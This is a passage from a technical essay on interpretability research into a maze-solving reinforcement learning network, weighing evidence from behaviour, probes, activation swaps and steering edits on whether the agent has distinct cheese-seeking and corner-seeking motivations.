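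One weakness is that the team also judged the results. One reader declined to give a number for a related item, which began "We will conclude that", and wrote "conclude what you want". The team's expectations did affect what it saw. Mini and colleagues admit that they had expected a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and for a while dismissed runs that fitted neither as exceptions. They later decided that the network's goals were richer than those two. Another commenter suggested predictions of the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this, and if not, that", because a wrong prediction alone lets people explain the error away and keep their favourite assumptions.

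Turner did publish probabilities for a different set of claims. Early in the project he had found that subtracting a certain vector from the network's activations made the mouse ignore the cheese in a few mazes. He then estimated how far the technique would generalize:

| Claim about editing activations this way | Early in project | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
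| Does at least as well as a more elaborate edit from earlier research | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Can quickly remove or change a language model's values | 60% | 35% | 65% |

The estimates fell mainly because a few other vectors had failed on the maze network, and then rose with new results. Turner later claimed credit for the third prediction, pointing to his own group's work on GPT-2 and to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's language model that the company had edited by changing the model's activations. These predictions test whether the technique is useful rather than whether shard theory is true, since a network without shards might be just as easy to edit.

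### Shards or a utility function, again

A gated influence and a single utility function can produce identical choices, so behaviour alone can't show which of them a network has. Grietzer asked only whether one description predicts the mouse's behaviour better or more simply. A utility function that gives the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounts both by the number of steps can't explain any effect of straight-line distance. One that could would need to combine several distances in ways that seem contrived. It is more natural to say that several influences compete, and that each is stronger in situations like those in which it was reinforced.

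Grietzer also described a rival explanation that he thought deserved a fair test. In it, the agent gets some value each turn for being near the top right and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. This might account for the two effects he was confident about. He doubted it would hold up in a numerical comparison, but he hadn't run one.

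Without that comparison, the 82.4% doesn't favour either side. The regression is not a model of shards, because a utility function that used the same three distances could make the same predictions. Grietzer suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would count against a fixed utility function over destinations. But as he points out, data from the decision square alone can't show this, because they capture only one moment in each run.

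In the comments, a reader argued that the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. The reader expected that as agents improve, describing them as choosing actions for their consequences becomes simpler and more accurate, and that this becomes a better description than the shard one by the time they reach human-level ability. One of the authors disagreed and offered to bet. The network reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and a version with a quarter of the channels also learned the task, so it did not seem weak. The author added that an agent made of shards can still weigh consequences, but it has no search procedure that optimizes the same objective in every situation.

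The reader and the author came closest to a concrete test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The reader would have bet at even odds that an agent trained with DreamerV3 on the same mazes would find the cheese more than 90% of the time when the cheese could be anywhere, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time. The author would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%.

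It isn't clear that the bet would have settled much. An agent that always gets the cheese could have one utility function or one dominant cheese shard, since both predict the same behaviour. Failures would be more informative. The reader asked where an agent trained with cheese in both the top-right and bottom-right corners would end up when it missed the cheese. The author guessed far to the right, and either high or low, but didn't know whether to expect one shard for going right, a separate shard for each corner, or something else. A theory that allows all of these is hard to refute by testing predictions.

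### Telling a goal from a habit

The second criterion requires an influence toward an outcome, and a habit of making certain moves doesn't count. To tell them apart, a researcher can keep the outcome the same and change the moves needed to reach it, by moving the target, changing the starting point or blocking the usual route.

Mini and colleagues moved the target systematically. In each of 100 mazes, they put the cheese on every square in turn and calculated how strongly the network favoured the direct path there. If the path takes $t$ moves and the network gives the correct move at step $i$ the probability $p_i$, their measure is

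$$P_{\text{path}} = \sqrt[t]{p_0 \, p_1 \cdots p_{t-1}}$$

Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable. If each move has a 0.9 probability of being correct, the chance of following a path without error is 35% for 10 moves and 1.5% for 40, but the measure is 0.9 for both. The researchers compared this with the same measure in mazes without cheese, because the mouse tends toward the top right anyway. Placing cheese on a square raised the measure for the path to it more than any of their edits to the activations did.

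Changing the mouse's starting position is easy because the network has no memory. A habit of moving right would send the mouse right from either side of the cheese, while an influence toward the cheese should change direction depending on which side the mouse is on. The team's plots of the action probabilities at every square show the mouse generally heading for the cheese when it is near and for the top right otherwise. There are exceptions, such as a maze where a mouse three squares north of the cheese heads for the corner.

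Blocking the route doesn't work here. The mazes have no loops, so a blocked corridor puts the cheese out of reach. A researcher could build mazes with two routes, but the network wasn't trained on such mazes, so a failure might only show that it can't handle them.

The mouse finds cheese in thousands of unfamiliar mazes, in places where the cheese never was in training. A fixed sequence of moves couldn't do that, but a more flexible habit could, such as "take the corridor that leads to the yellow square". To separate goals from such habits in animals, psychologists make the reward less valuable, for instance by feeding a rat until it is full, and check whether the animal still works for it. Researchers can't run this test on the maze network. It never receives reward as an input, so they can't signal that cheese is now worth less, and retraining it would change the network under study.

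Researchers have also tried to put a number on goal-directedness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The idea is to see how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, perhaps imperfectly, than by guessing at random. For a single choice among $n$ actions, it comes down to

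$$\max_{\beta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta U(s,a)}$$

where $U$ is the proposed utility function, $\beta$ is how consistently the agent pursues it, and the average is over what the agent actually does. An agent that chooses at random scores 0.

The toy mouse from the previous section picks the cheese with probability 0.73 when the cheese is near and 0.27 when it is far. Suppose both cases are equally common. A utility function that always values the cheese above the corner by the same amount must predict the same probability in both cases. Its best prediction is 0.5, so the score is 0. A utility function that assigns a higher value to the cheese when it is near and to the corner when the cheese is far predicts the mouse exactly and scores 0.11, compared with 0.69 for a perfectly consistent mouse. The measure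 can therefore detect a preference that depends on context if the proposed utility function includes that context.

MacDermott and colleagues also define the measure for a whole class of utility functions or for a set of variables, so a researcher could ask whether the mouse's behaviour is directed at the cheese's position without knowing how much it values cheese. The result still depends on the mazes, because in training mazes pursuing the cheese and pursuing the corner require nearly the same moves, so both hypotheses would score well. The score also depends only on the probabilities of the choices, so it would be 0.11 for all three toy mice from the previous section, whether or not they have a separate cheese part.

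## Evidence from reading internal activity

A researcher can record the numbers a network computes and look for some that change with the cheese. This tests the first criterion more directly than behaviour can, because it shows whether a candidate is active on a given picture. It can't test the second criterion, because recording them doesn't change what the mouse does.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

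The team studying the maze network built a maze editor and a display that showed the new activations after every edit. Grietzer looked through the channels of the layer about halfway through the network, focusing on those that changed when the cheese was removed. He noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative activations elsewhere. When someone moved the cheese to the left, the positive activations moved left too. Mini and colleagues checked all 128 channels and found eleven whose activations visibly shifted with the cheese's position.

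The team selected channels by eye and stated no threshold, so another person might have picked eight channels or fifteen. A simple score would help, such as how often a channel's highest activation falls in the cell that contains the cheese. For a channel that peaked at random, this would happen in about one in 256 pictures. Visual inspection also misses information spread thinly over many channels, and the team's later experiments suggested that the cheese also affects the network's actions in other ways.

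Channels that look alike may also do different things. Mini and colleagues found evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently, even though both track the cheese's location. They also suspect that they picked channels with unusually large effects on the mouse's actions, which would make a comparison with randomly chosen channels less fair.

It isn't clear when channel 55 is inactive. Its negative values show no obvious pattern. The next block of layers begins by setting negative numbers to zero, but a shortcut connection carries the original values past that block, so they could still affect the action. The team thinks the negative values are mostly noise.

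A channel can also follow the cheese simply because it responds to the cheese's colour. In a convolutional layer, any filter that does this produces a patch of activity that moves with the cheese, and some filters might do so before any training. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would show how many of the eleven channels need a history of reward to explain them.

A commenter asked why the team called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One team member replied that several channels encode the cheese's position, and that each seems to start a computation that encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Another argued that any motivation must reduce to parts that don't look motivational on their own. That is true, but it supports calling the channel an input to a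 cheese shard rather than the shard itself.

The network's structure supports the same conclusion. At this depth, each activation depends on a limited patch of the picture. When the mouse is far enough from the cheese, it can't affect the activations at the cheese's position, so they can't weaken as it moves farther away. If the cheese's influence does weaken with distance, the weakening has to happen later in the network.

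### Cheese in an empty maze

A later study of the same network looked for that change. Its author proposed that cheese affects the mouse's moves only within some distance, and tested this in 15 by 15 mazes with no walls.

With neither walls nor cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only near the edges and corners, and its preferred moves in the middle looked arbitrary. This counts somewhat against a simple goal of reaching the top-right corner, although the network had not been trained on mazes without walls, so its behaviour there may not reflect what it does in ordinary mazes. With cheese in the top-right corner, the mouse headed there decisively from much of the maze, but not all of it. Placing cheese in each of the other three corners and near the centre changed the moves a lot near the cheese and hardly at all far from it.

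The author then trained logistic regression probes on the activations of one layer to detect whether a picture contained cheese. Half of the pictures did. To see how concentrated the information was, the author gave each probe only the $k$ activations most correlated with the presence of cheese, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 1,000.

Given enough activations, probes detected the cheese reliably in every layer, and most reached perfect accuracy. The author had expected them to succeed in early layers and fail in later ones when the mouse was far from the cheese. A sudden drop in accuracy might then have marked the layer where the network "decides" whether to pursue it. Probes on the output of the first residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it) needed more than 100 activations, and those on the second block needed more than 50. On the third, which is the layer with the eleven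 channels, a single activation was enough. Accuracy fell only at the policy's final outputs, to 90%.

Perfect accuracy is not very impressive here, because a linear rule could detect the cheese from the raw pixels by adding up their colour values. An empty 15 by 15 maze has 225 squares for the mouse, so there are only 225 different pictures without cheese, and anything besides the maze and the mouse must be cheese. The probes therefore show that the network keeps the information about whether cheese is present, but not that it has learned to compute it.

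The probe's 90% accuracy limits how local the cheese's influence can be. If cheese changed the final outputs only when it was within four squares of the mouse both horizontally and vertically, it would affect them in about 26% of possible placements. In the rest, the outputs would be the same as without cheese, so a probe could do no better than guess "no cheese", and its overall accuracy would be at most about 63%. Since the probe did much better, distant cheese must usually leave some trace in the outputs. Part of that trace may cancel out when the network converts the outputs into probabilities, but the influence seems to weaken gradually with distance rather than stop at a cutoff.

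### Measuring how the effect fades

To find where distance starts to matter, the author compared activations with and without cheese while the mouse stayed put. For a layer with $n$ activations, the measure was

$$D = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{cheese}} - x_{\text{no cheese}} \rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is the typical change in one activation. The cheese stayed in the bottom-left corner while the mouse moved away along the diagonal, from the neighbouring square to the opposite corner.

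$D$ hardly depended on the mouse's position in the early layers. From the first residual block of the network's third and last stage onward, $D$ was larger when the mouse was near the cheese. The effect was strongest in the fully connected layer just before the outputs, where $D$ peaked with the mouse next to the cheese and had fallen sharply by about four diagonal squares away. Cheese changed the mouse's moves within roughly the same range.

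The flat early layers are expected given the architecture. Comparing layers is less reliable than comparing distances, because some layers have larger activations to begin with, and dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ corrects only for the number of activations. The diagonal also confounds distance with location, since the mouse gets closer to the top right as it gets farther from the cheese. The author also points out that the fully connected layer feeds the critic. A peak there may partly reflect a prediction of imminent reward, which wouldn't move the mouse.

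A last set of probes estimated the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese, scored by $R^2$, the share of the variation in distance that a probe accounts for. Probes on early layers scored poorly however many activations they used. In the layer with the eleven channels, a probe with 10,000 activations reached 0.98. Probes did best overall in the layer where $D$ first began to depend on distance, and even a single activation there carried a good deal of information.

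We learn more about the network from these results than from the presence probes. In an empty maze, a linear probe on the raw pixels can only add a number for the mouse's square to a number for the cheese's square, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in distance. The network must have combined the two positions for a linear probe on its activations to reach 0.98. We don't know whether the network uses the distance to decide when to pursue cheese, because the author didn't change any activations.

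### Where to measure whether a shard is active

The study's central finding is that the presence of cheese can be decoded at every layer and at every distance, but the cheese affects the mouse's moves mostly when it is nearby. Anyone who mistook this always-present representation for the shard would conclude that the shard is always active and wrongly reject the first criterion.

So a claim that a shard is active needs a measurement at the point where it affects the decision. One such measure compares the log-odds of two moves with and without cheese:

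$$I(s) = \log\frac{\pi(a_{\text{cheese}} \mid s)}{\pi(a_{\text{corner}} \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_{\text{cheese}} \mid s')}{\pi(a_{\text{corner}} \mid s')}$$

Here $s$ is a picture with the mouse at the decision square, and $s'$ is the same picture with the cheese deleted. The moves toward the cheese and the corner in $s$ are $a_{\text{cheese}}$ and $a_{\text{corner}}$. For the toy mouse with log-odds of $2g-1$, $I$ is 2 when the cheese is near and 0 when it is far. A probe for the presence of cheese could correctly detect it in both cases.

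This measures the combined effect of everything in the network that responds to cheese, not the share that comes from channel 55.

### What a probe can show

Probes have two general limits. A network may not use the information a probe finds, as the maze results illustrate. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. For example, a large enough probe could learn to solve a maze from the raw picture, but that wouldn't mean the picture contains a plan.

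Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, which simply register what is there. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as their materials. Their remedy was the control task, in which the same kind of probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. For a language model, each word might get a random part of speech, which the probe can only memorize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

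$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{target}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so it may have reached 95% more by memorizing than by reading the network's activity. A probe with 90% on the real task and 55% on the control is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

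The choice of control matters when interpreting a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control.

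The maze network needs a similar control. A probe trained to predict from the activations at the decision square whether the mouse will take the cheese could do fairly well by detecting the cheese's distance from the corner, which was the best single predictor in the behavioural data. Shuffling the outcomes among mazes with the cheese on the same square would show whether the probe had found anything beyond the cheese's position.

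Control tasks have their own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real labels, even though the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations can't contain the answers to a random task. In the maze, if each square where the cheese could be had a random label, a probe could easily read those labels from a network that recorded the cheese's position precisely. The probe's low selectivity would then be partly due to the precision of that record.

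### Probes for plans and goals in other agents

Another safeguard is to train the same probe on the network's input. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, a linear probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at that square and had 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle. They did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped a lot on the raw board but hardly at all on the activations, so the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

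These labels describe what the agent will do, so they are closer to its decision than a record of where the cheese is. Bush and colleagues still treated probing as one of three steps. They also watched the plans form and change, then altered them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

A goal that can be decoded from a network may not be the network's own. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports linear probes that recover subgoals from a model trained to predict recorded, goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The training data never named the subgoals, but a model can represent another agent's goal because that helps to predict the agent's next move. In that case, the representation did not come from reward for reaching the goal.

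In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids written as text. Each probe took the model's activations and a cell's coordinates, and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. On 11 by 11 grids, a small neural network probe was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. They infer that the model encodes its surroundings non-linearly.

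That inference seems too strong. A linear probe that takes activations and a cell's coordinates as input adds their contributions together, so the activations shift the score of every cell in a grid by the same amount. The probe therefore could not pick out the goal's cell even if the model encoded the goal's coordinates linearly. Training a linear probe to predict the goal's coordinates directly from the activations would be a fairer test.

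Arghal and colleagues address the worry about powerful probes better when they decode the agent's next ten moves. The decoder had to output all ten at once, so it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. They also varied the decoder's size. If it had been solving the maze itself, larger versions should have done consistently better, but two-layer decoders often did better than four-layer ones. The two-layer version got the next move right 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing.

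Even so, probes could read the goal's position in places where changing the activations had no effect on the model's moves. The probes had worked at the markers around the prompt, but replacing a single layer's activations there did not change the moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model output its action.

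## Evidence from replacing and editing internal activity

The simplest way to test whether the mouse's moves depend on channel 55 is to set the whole channel to zero. When Grietzer did this in dozens of mazes, the mouse's pull toward the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, with no other visible change in its behaviour. Zeroing a channel can show that behaviour depends on it, but not what information it carries.

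### Swapping activity between mazes

Resampling can show this, because the replacement values come from another maze that the researcher chooses. Mini and colleagues used it on the eleven channels that follow the cheese:

1. Take a maze, A, and generate another, B, with different walls but the cheese in the same place.
2. Run the network on B and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on A as far as that layer, then overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values. The other 117 channels keep their own values.
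4. Let the network finish the calculation, and compare the action probabilities with the unedited ones.

They repeated the last two steps with the mouse on every free square of A. Then they did the whole thing again with B's cheese somewhere else.

The test follows the logic of a method called causal scrubbing. If part of a network affects the output through only one fact about the input, randomizing everything else about the input to that part shouldn't change the output. The hypothesis here is that the eleven channels affect the mouse's moves only through the cheese's position. If so, replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese in the same position should not change the moves. Replacing them with activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other position. The first swap alone is not enough, because channels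 with no effect on the moves would pass it.

Unlike zeroing, resampling gives each channel values that it has in some maze. The combination can still be unnatural, because when B's cheese is in a different place, the eleven channels mark one location while any other part of the network that responds to cheese still marks another.

In individual mazes, the mouse mostly behaved as the hypothesis predicts. When Mini and colleagues swapped in activations from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to that spot. When the activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, it usually headed for the top right instead, much as it often ignores real cheese that far from the top right corner. So whatever makes the mouse less likely to go to cheese far from that corner also applies when the cheese's position comes from swapped-in activations.

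They then counted how often the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed that action in 40% of cases when the cheese in B was elsewhere and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that size over so many mazes.

The 40% measures how often the swap changed the top action, which is different from how often the swap worked. Often the mouse ought to make the same move after the swap, because the new position lies in the same direction or because the mouse was going to the corner anyway. A useful comparison would be how often the top action changes when someone actually moves the cheese in A to its position in B.

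If the channels affected the moves only through the cheese's position, the 11% would be zero. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also have a weak effect through something else. They don't identify it, but it could be anything that differs between A and B, such as the walls around the cheese. The count may exaggerate the effect. If the network gives one move a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49, a tiny change reverses their order and is counted, whereas a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 isn't. Measuring the shift in log-odds would avoid both problems.

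The same project also measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes, and this result is less favourable. As controls, the team resampled eleven other randomly chosen channels and also compared channel 55 with one random channel, channel 52.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
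| Eleven others | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Preserving the cheese's position when swapping activations makes a difference for the eleven channels that track it and not for the others, as it should. But in those eleven, a swap that preserves the position still causes 70% as much change as one that doesn't. Turner had expected a clearer result.

Part of the trouble is that averaging over squares can hide an important change. Suppose a maze has 100 free squares, and a swap moves 50 percentage points of probability from one action to another only at the decision square. That change could entirely determine where the mouse goes, but the average change would be just 0.5 percentage points. One commenter suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it, which seems better, since changes in dead ends it never enters would hardly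 count. So far, there is good evidence that the eleven channels carry the cheese's position to the decision, and fairly good evidence that they also carry other information.

### Steering the mouse with one number

Turner guessed that moving the positive patch in channel 55 would move the mouse. He and his colleagues settled on an edit that sets one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, in the cell that corresponds to the target. They picked 5.5 by trying different values on one maze. With this edit, the mouse often goes to the target region and ignores the real cheese.

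Steering the mouse by changing activations doesn't work everywhere. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, a team member estimated offhand that changing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

After the edit, channel 55 marks one place while the other ten channels still mark the real cheese, yet the mouse finds its way through the corridors to the new place. This is good evidence against the explanation that the edit merely damages the network. The contradictory channels could easily have disrupted the mouse's navigation, for example if the network had used the cheese to work out where the top right was.

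The team also replaced the rest of channel 55, where most values are slightly negative, with a uniform value of about −0.2. The mouse still went to the target, and the real cheese attracted it slightly less, presumably because the replacement erased the patch marking the real cheese. The positive patch therefore seems to account for most of the channel's effect on where the mouse goes.

To measure retargeting, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each square of a maze in turn. They scored each attempt by the normalized path probability, the same geometric mean of move probabilities they used when they moved the cheese. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

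An average score of 0.647 doesn't mean that the mouse reaches the target 65% of the time. If the mouse makes nine moves of a ten-move path correctly with probability 0.99 each, but makes the correct turn at the one junction with probability 0.01, it almost never arrives, yet its score is still 0.63. Small differences in the score can also matter. On a 20-move path, going from 0.647 to 0.695 makes an error-free run about four times as likely, though still very unlikely.

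Comparing the score with the unedited network's is therefore more informative than looking at the score alone. In a test on 100 mazes, editing the seven channels that the team calls effective raised the average score for targets at every distance from the route between the mouse's start and the top-right corner. Targets farther from that route were still harder to reach.

Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms, which they haven't found. This is plausible, but some of the shortfall could come from the crudeness of the edit. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activity in the eleven channels, with a different strength in each, whereas the edit sets one cell in every channel to the same number. Resampling all eleven channels from a maze with real cheese on the target square would test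 this explanation. If the mouse still went to that square less reliably than it goes to real cheese, the missing influence would have to run through other parts of the network.

### From the cheese's position to a move

In July 2023, a participant in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published a study of the same network that started near the output, at the last convolutional layer before the fully connected layers that choose the move. The aim was to find where the network goes wrong when the mouse heads for the corner instead of the cheese.

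The author made two mazes that differed by a single wall. In the first, the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese, and in the second it had to go right. Channel 121's activations added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second, and a high total went with "up" in other mazes too. Channel 73 behaved the same way for "right". Other channels seemed to correspond to left, down or a combination of directions, but the author confirmed the pattern on random mazes only for channels 121 and 73.

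In mazes like those in training, a high total in one of these two channels reliably pointed along the path to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, it often pointed along the path to the corner. The figures for channel 73 show this well. The author took mazes in which the mouse stood at the decision square and the channel's total was above 30:

| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
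|---|---|---|
| Path to the cheese leads right | 98% | 33% |
| Path to the corner leads right | 2% | 67% |
| Mouse's most likely move is right | 98% | 98% |

The channel's connection with the move is the same in both columns, but its connection with the cheese does not hold in both. This suggests that the network has done much of the choosing between cheese and corner by the last convolutional layer. The author cautions that the decision square is usually closer to the cheese and the corner in the first group of mazes, which may account for some of the difference.

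These are correlations, so the author also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The unedited mouse reached the cheese in 40% of the mazes, and the edited mouse in 52%. Only the edited mouse succeeded in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the unedited mouse in 3.5%.

The result supports the claim that channel 121 pushes the mouse up. It doesn't make the channel a candidate for a shard, because the second criterion requires an influence toward an outcome rather than just a direction. The author chose mazes in which going up is usually a mistake, so removing any upward push should help the mouse in those mazes. If the cheese were in the top left, the same deletion should make the mouse worse at finding it. The channel pushes upward whether the cheese or the corner lies that way, so a cheese shard and a corner shard would both act through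 it.

From this the author sketched how the network might work. Components respond to different inputs, each pushes toward a particular move, and the last layers add up the pushes. The mouse moves toward the cheese if the total for that move is higher, and toward the corner otherwise. A commenter remarked that this was basically the shard theory picture. The two are similar, but this layer is a poor place to look for separate shards because the same few channels carry the pushes for both destinations. Those channels also don't carry all of the influence. When the author zeroed 16 channels that seemed important for the original pair of mazes, many of the mouse's moves changed, but it would still have gone to the cheese.

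The two projects found the cheese's position encoded halfway through the network and a direction of movement near the end. The layers in between must convert the position into a direction and determine whether the network pursues the cheese. Neither project edited those layers.

### A belief about the cheese or a wish for it

The gap matters for the objection that the eleven channels encode only a belief about where the cheese is. A commenter raised this objection with the team, arguing that when the cheese moves, the obvious thing to change inside the agent is its model of the cheese's location. On this view, resampling and retargeting both give the mouse a false belief about where the cheese is, which changes where it goes but not what it wants.

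All the results from the eleven channels fit this reading. Moving the cheese in the picture also retargets the mouse, more effectively than the edits do, but the pixels are not a motivation. The team suspects that another of its edits, subtracting a "cheese vector" from the activations, mostly works by hiding the cheese from the network.

One reader of Turner's questionnaire drew the distinction before seeing any results. The questionnaire asked whether the network would contain an activation that represents where the agent is trying to go, such that changing it redirects the agent. The reader answered about 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, but 15% if the question was about the inputs to the fully connected layers. Someone who expected only a cheese detector would therefore have predicted the retargeting result. The ARENA study examined the layer to which the reader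 gave 15% and found directions of movement there. In channel 121, high values occurred only around the mouse, not at a destination.

Turner replied that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a location in the maze, which tracks the cheese when cheese is present. The represented cheese position is one component of that computation, so editing channel 55 edits the motivation.

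This use of the word is consistent, and it fits the definition of a shard as an influence on decisions, which doesn't require beliefs and desires to be separate. But it is too broad, because it counts every stage that carries the cheese's position toward the decision as part of the motivation, including the first layer that responds to yellow pixels. It also hides a difference that matters for the second criterion. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would need the cheese's position just as much, and its channel 55 might look exactly the same. If so, the whole computation must be cheese-seeking because of how later layers use the position.

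The commenter's remaining worry was that editing beliefs doesn't give dependable control over the kind of thing an agent does if the agent is clever enough to make complicated plans. For example, an engineer who wants the agent to pet every cat it meets can't get that by editing where it thinks the cats are. The commenter thought other parts of the agent might allow such control, and would reserve the word "values" for those. Turner agreed about the limits of editing beliefs, but said he mainly wanted to understand how learned motivations are structured and how training shapes them, rather than to control agents this way.

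By the end, they did not seem to disagree about what the edits had done to the mouse. The commenter's distinction is more useful for testing for a shard because it leads to different predictions about edits that nobody has tried.

Grietzer's answer, that different channels start the pursuit of cheese under different conditions, is some evidence against the pure-belief reading. If the channels were only copies of a record, it shouldn't matter much which one someone edits, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, unlike editing channel 55 or 88. However, a record can also cover some parts of the maze better than others. Mini and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the later layers use any of these channels.

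### An experiment to separate the two

To separate the two readings, a researcher would keep the represented position fixed and change how much it counts. Suppose the network's score for each move $a$ at the decision square is

$$z_a = w\,d_a(c) + r_a$$

where $c$ is the represented position of the cheese, $d_a(c)$ is 1 if the move leads toward that position and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ is the weight given to the cheese, and $r_a$ is everything else, including the pull of the corner. Retargeting changes $c$, so a different move receives the bonus $w$. An edit to the motivation would change $w$ and leave $c$ alone. If the corner's pull is worth 1, lowering $w$ from 2 to 0.5 reduces the probability of choosing the cheese from 0.73 to 0.38, even though the network represents the cheese in the same place throughout.

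In the real network, $w$ probably varies from maze to maze, since the mouse pursues cheese in some and not in others, so some activations should encode it. To find them, a researcher could build pairs of mazes with the cheese and the mouse on the same squares, but with walls that make the mouse go for the cheese in only one of them. The team has already done something similar by lengthening the route to the cheese. If activations in the later layers differ consistently within such pairs, the cheese's position can't be the cause. Some of these activations will only reflect the walls, so the search would need many different layouts.

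The researcher would then resample the candidate activations between the two mazes of a pair. A probe trained to read the cheese's position from the same layer would show whether the edit had left that position intact. The possible results look like this:

| Measurement | Edit changes the position | Edit changes the weight | Edit damages the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at the decision square | Shifts toward the new position | Shifts toward or away from the real cheese | Unpredictable |
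| Position read by the probe | Moves | Stays | Becomes unreliable |
| Critic's response to the cheese's position | Follows the new position | Should survive | Weakens or disappears |
| Route to the corner when there is no cheese | Competent | Competent | Poor |

Repeating the test with the cheese on different sides of the mouse would rule out movement channels like 73.

An edit that stops the mouse from seeking cheese could have erased the cheese's position somewhere the probe doesn't read. Checking for this requires something other than the pursuit of cheese that uses the position. The critic is suitable because it uses the position to predict reward, but it has two limitations. It shares every layer with the policy up to the last fully connected one, so an edit after that point can't affect it and can't be tested this way. It also learned to predict the reward that this particular mouse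 gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese gets none, so the critic might itself depend on $w$. If the critic still responds to the cheese after an edit made before the split, that supports the view that the edit changed the motivation, but if the response disappears, the result is ambiguous.

A network that uses the cheese's position in two ways would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train a mouse to approach the cheese when the maze has one background colour and avoid it when it has another. Weakening the approach should leave the avoidance intact, while moving the represented position should redirect both. A success would show that training can produce a separable weight of this kind, but not that the original mouse has one, because the new network would have a different history of rewards.

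The original mouse may well not compute a common quantity for how strongly the cheese counts. Its later layers might turn each combination of walls and cheese position directly into a move. In that case, no edit could change the weight alone, and nothing inside the network would correspond to the commenter's distinction. Turner's broader sense of motivation would still apply, but the cheese shard would have to be the whole path from the cheese's position to the move, and nobody has traced most of that path.

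## Evidence from steering directions

Before anyone noticed channel 55, Turner tried a cruder edit on the same layer. He ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. When he subtracted this difference from the network's activations as the mouse moved around the maze, the mouse mostly stopped going to the cheese. A fixed set of numbers added to a layer's activations in this way is called a steering vector. Turner later cited steering vectors as evidence that the maze network has shards.

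### The cheese vector

Write $x(m, c, p)$ for the layer's activations when the maze has walls $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $p$. If $p_0$ is the starting square and $\varnothing$ means that there is no cheese, the cheese vector for that maze is

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = x(m, c, p_0) - x(m, \varnothing, p_0)$$

At every square, the edited network replaces its activations with

$$x'(m, c, p) = x(m, c, p) + \alpha \, v_{\text{cheese}}$$

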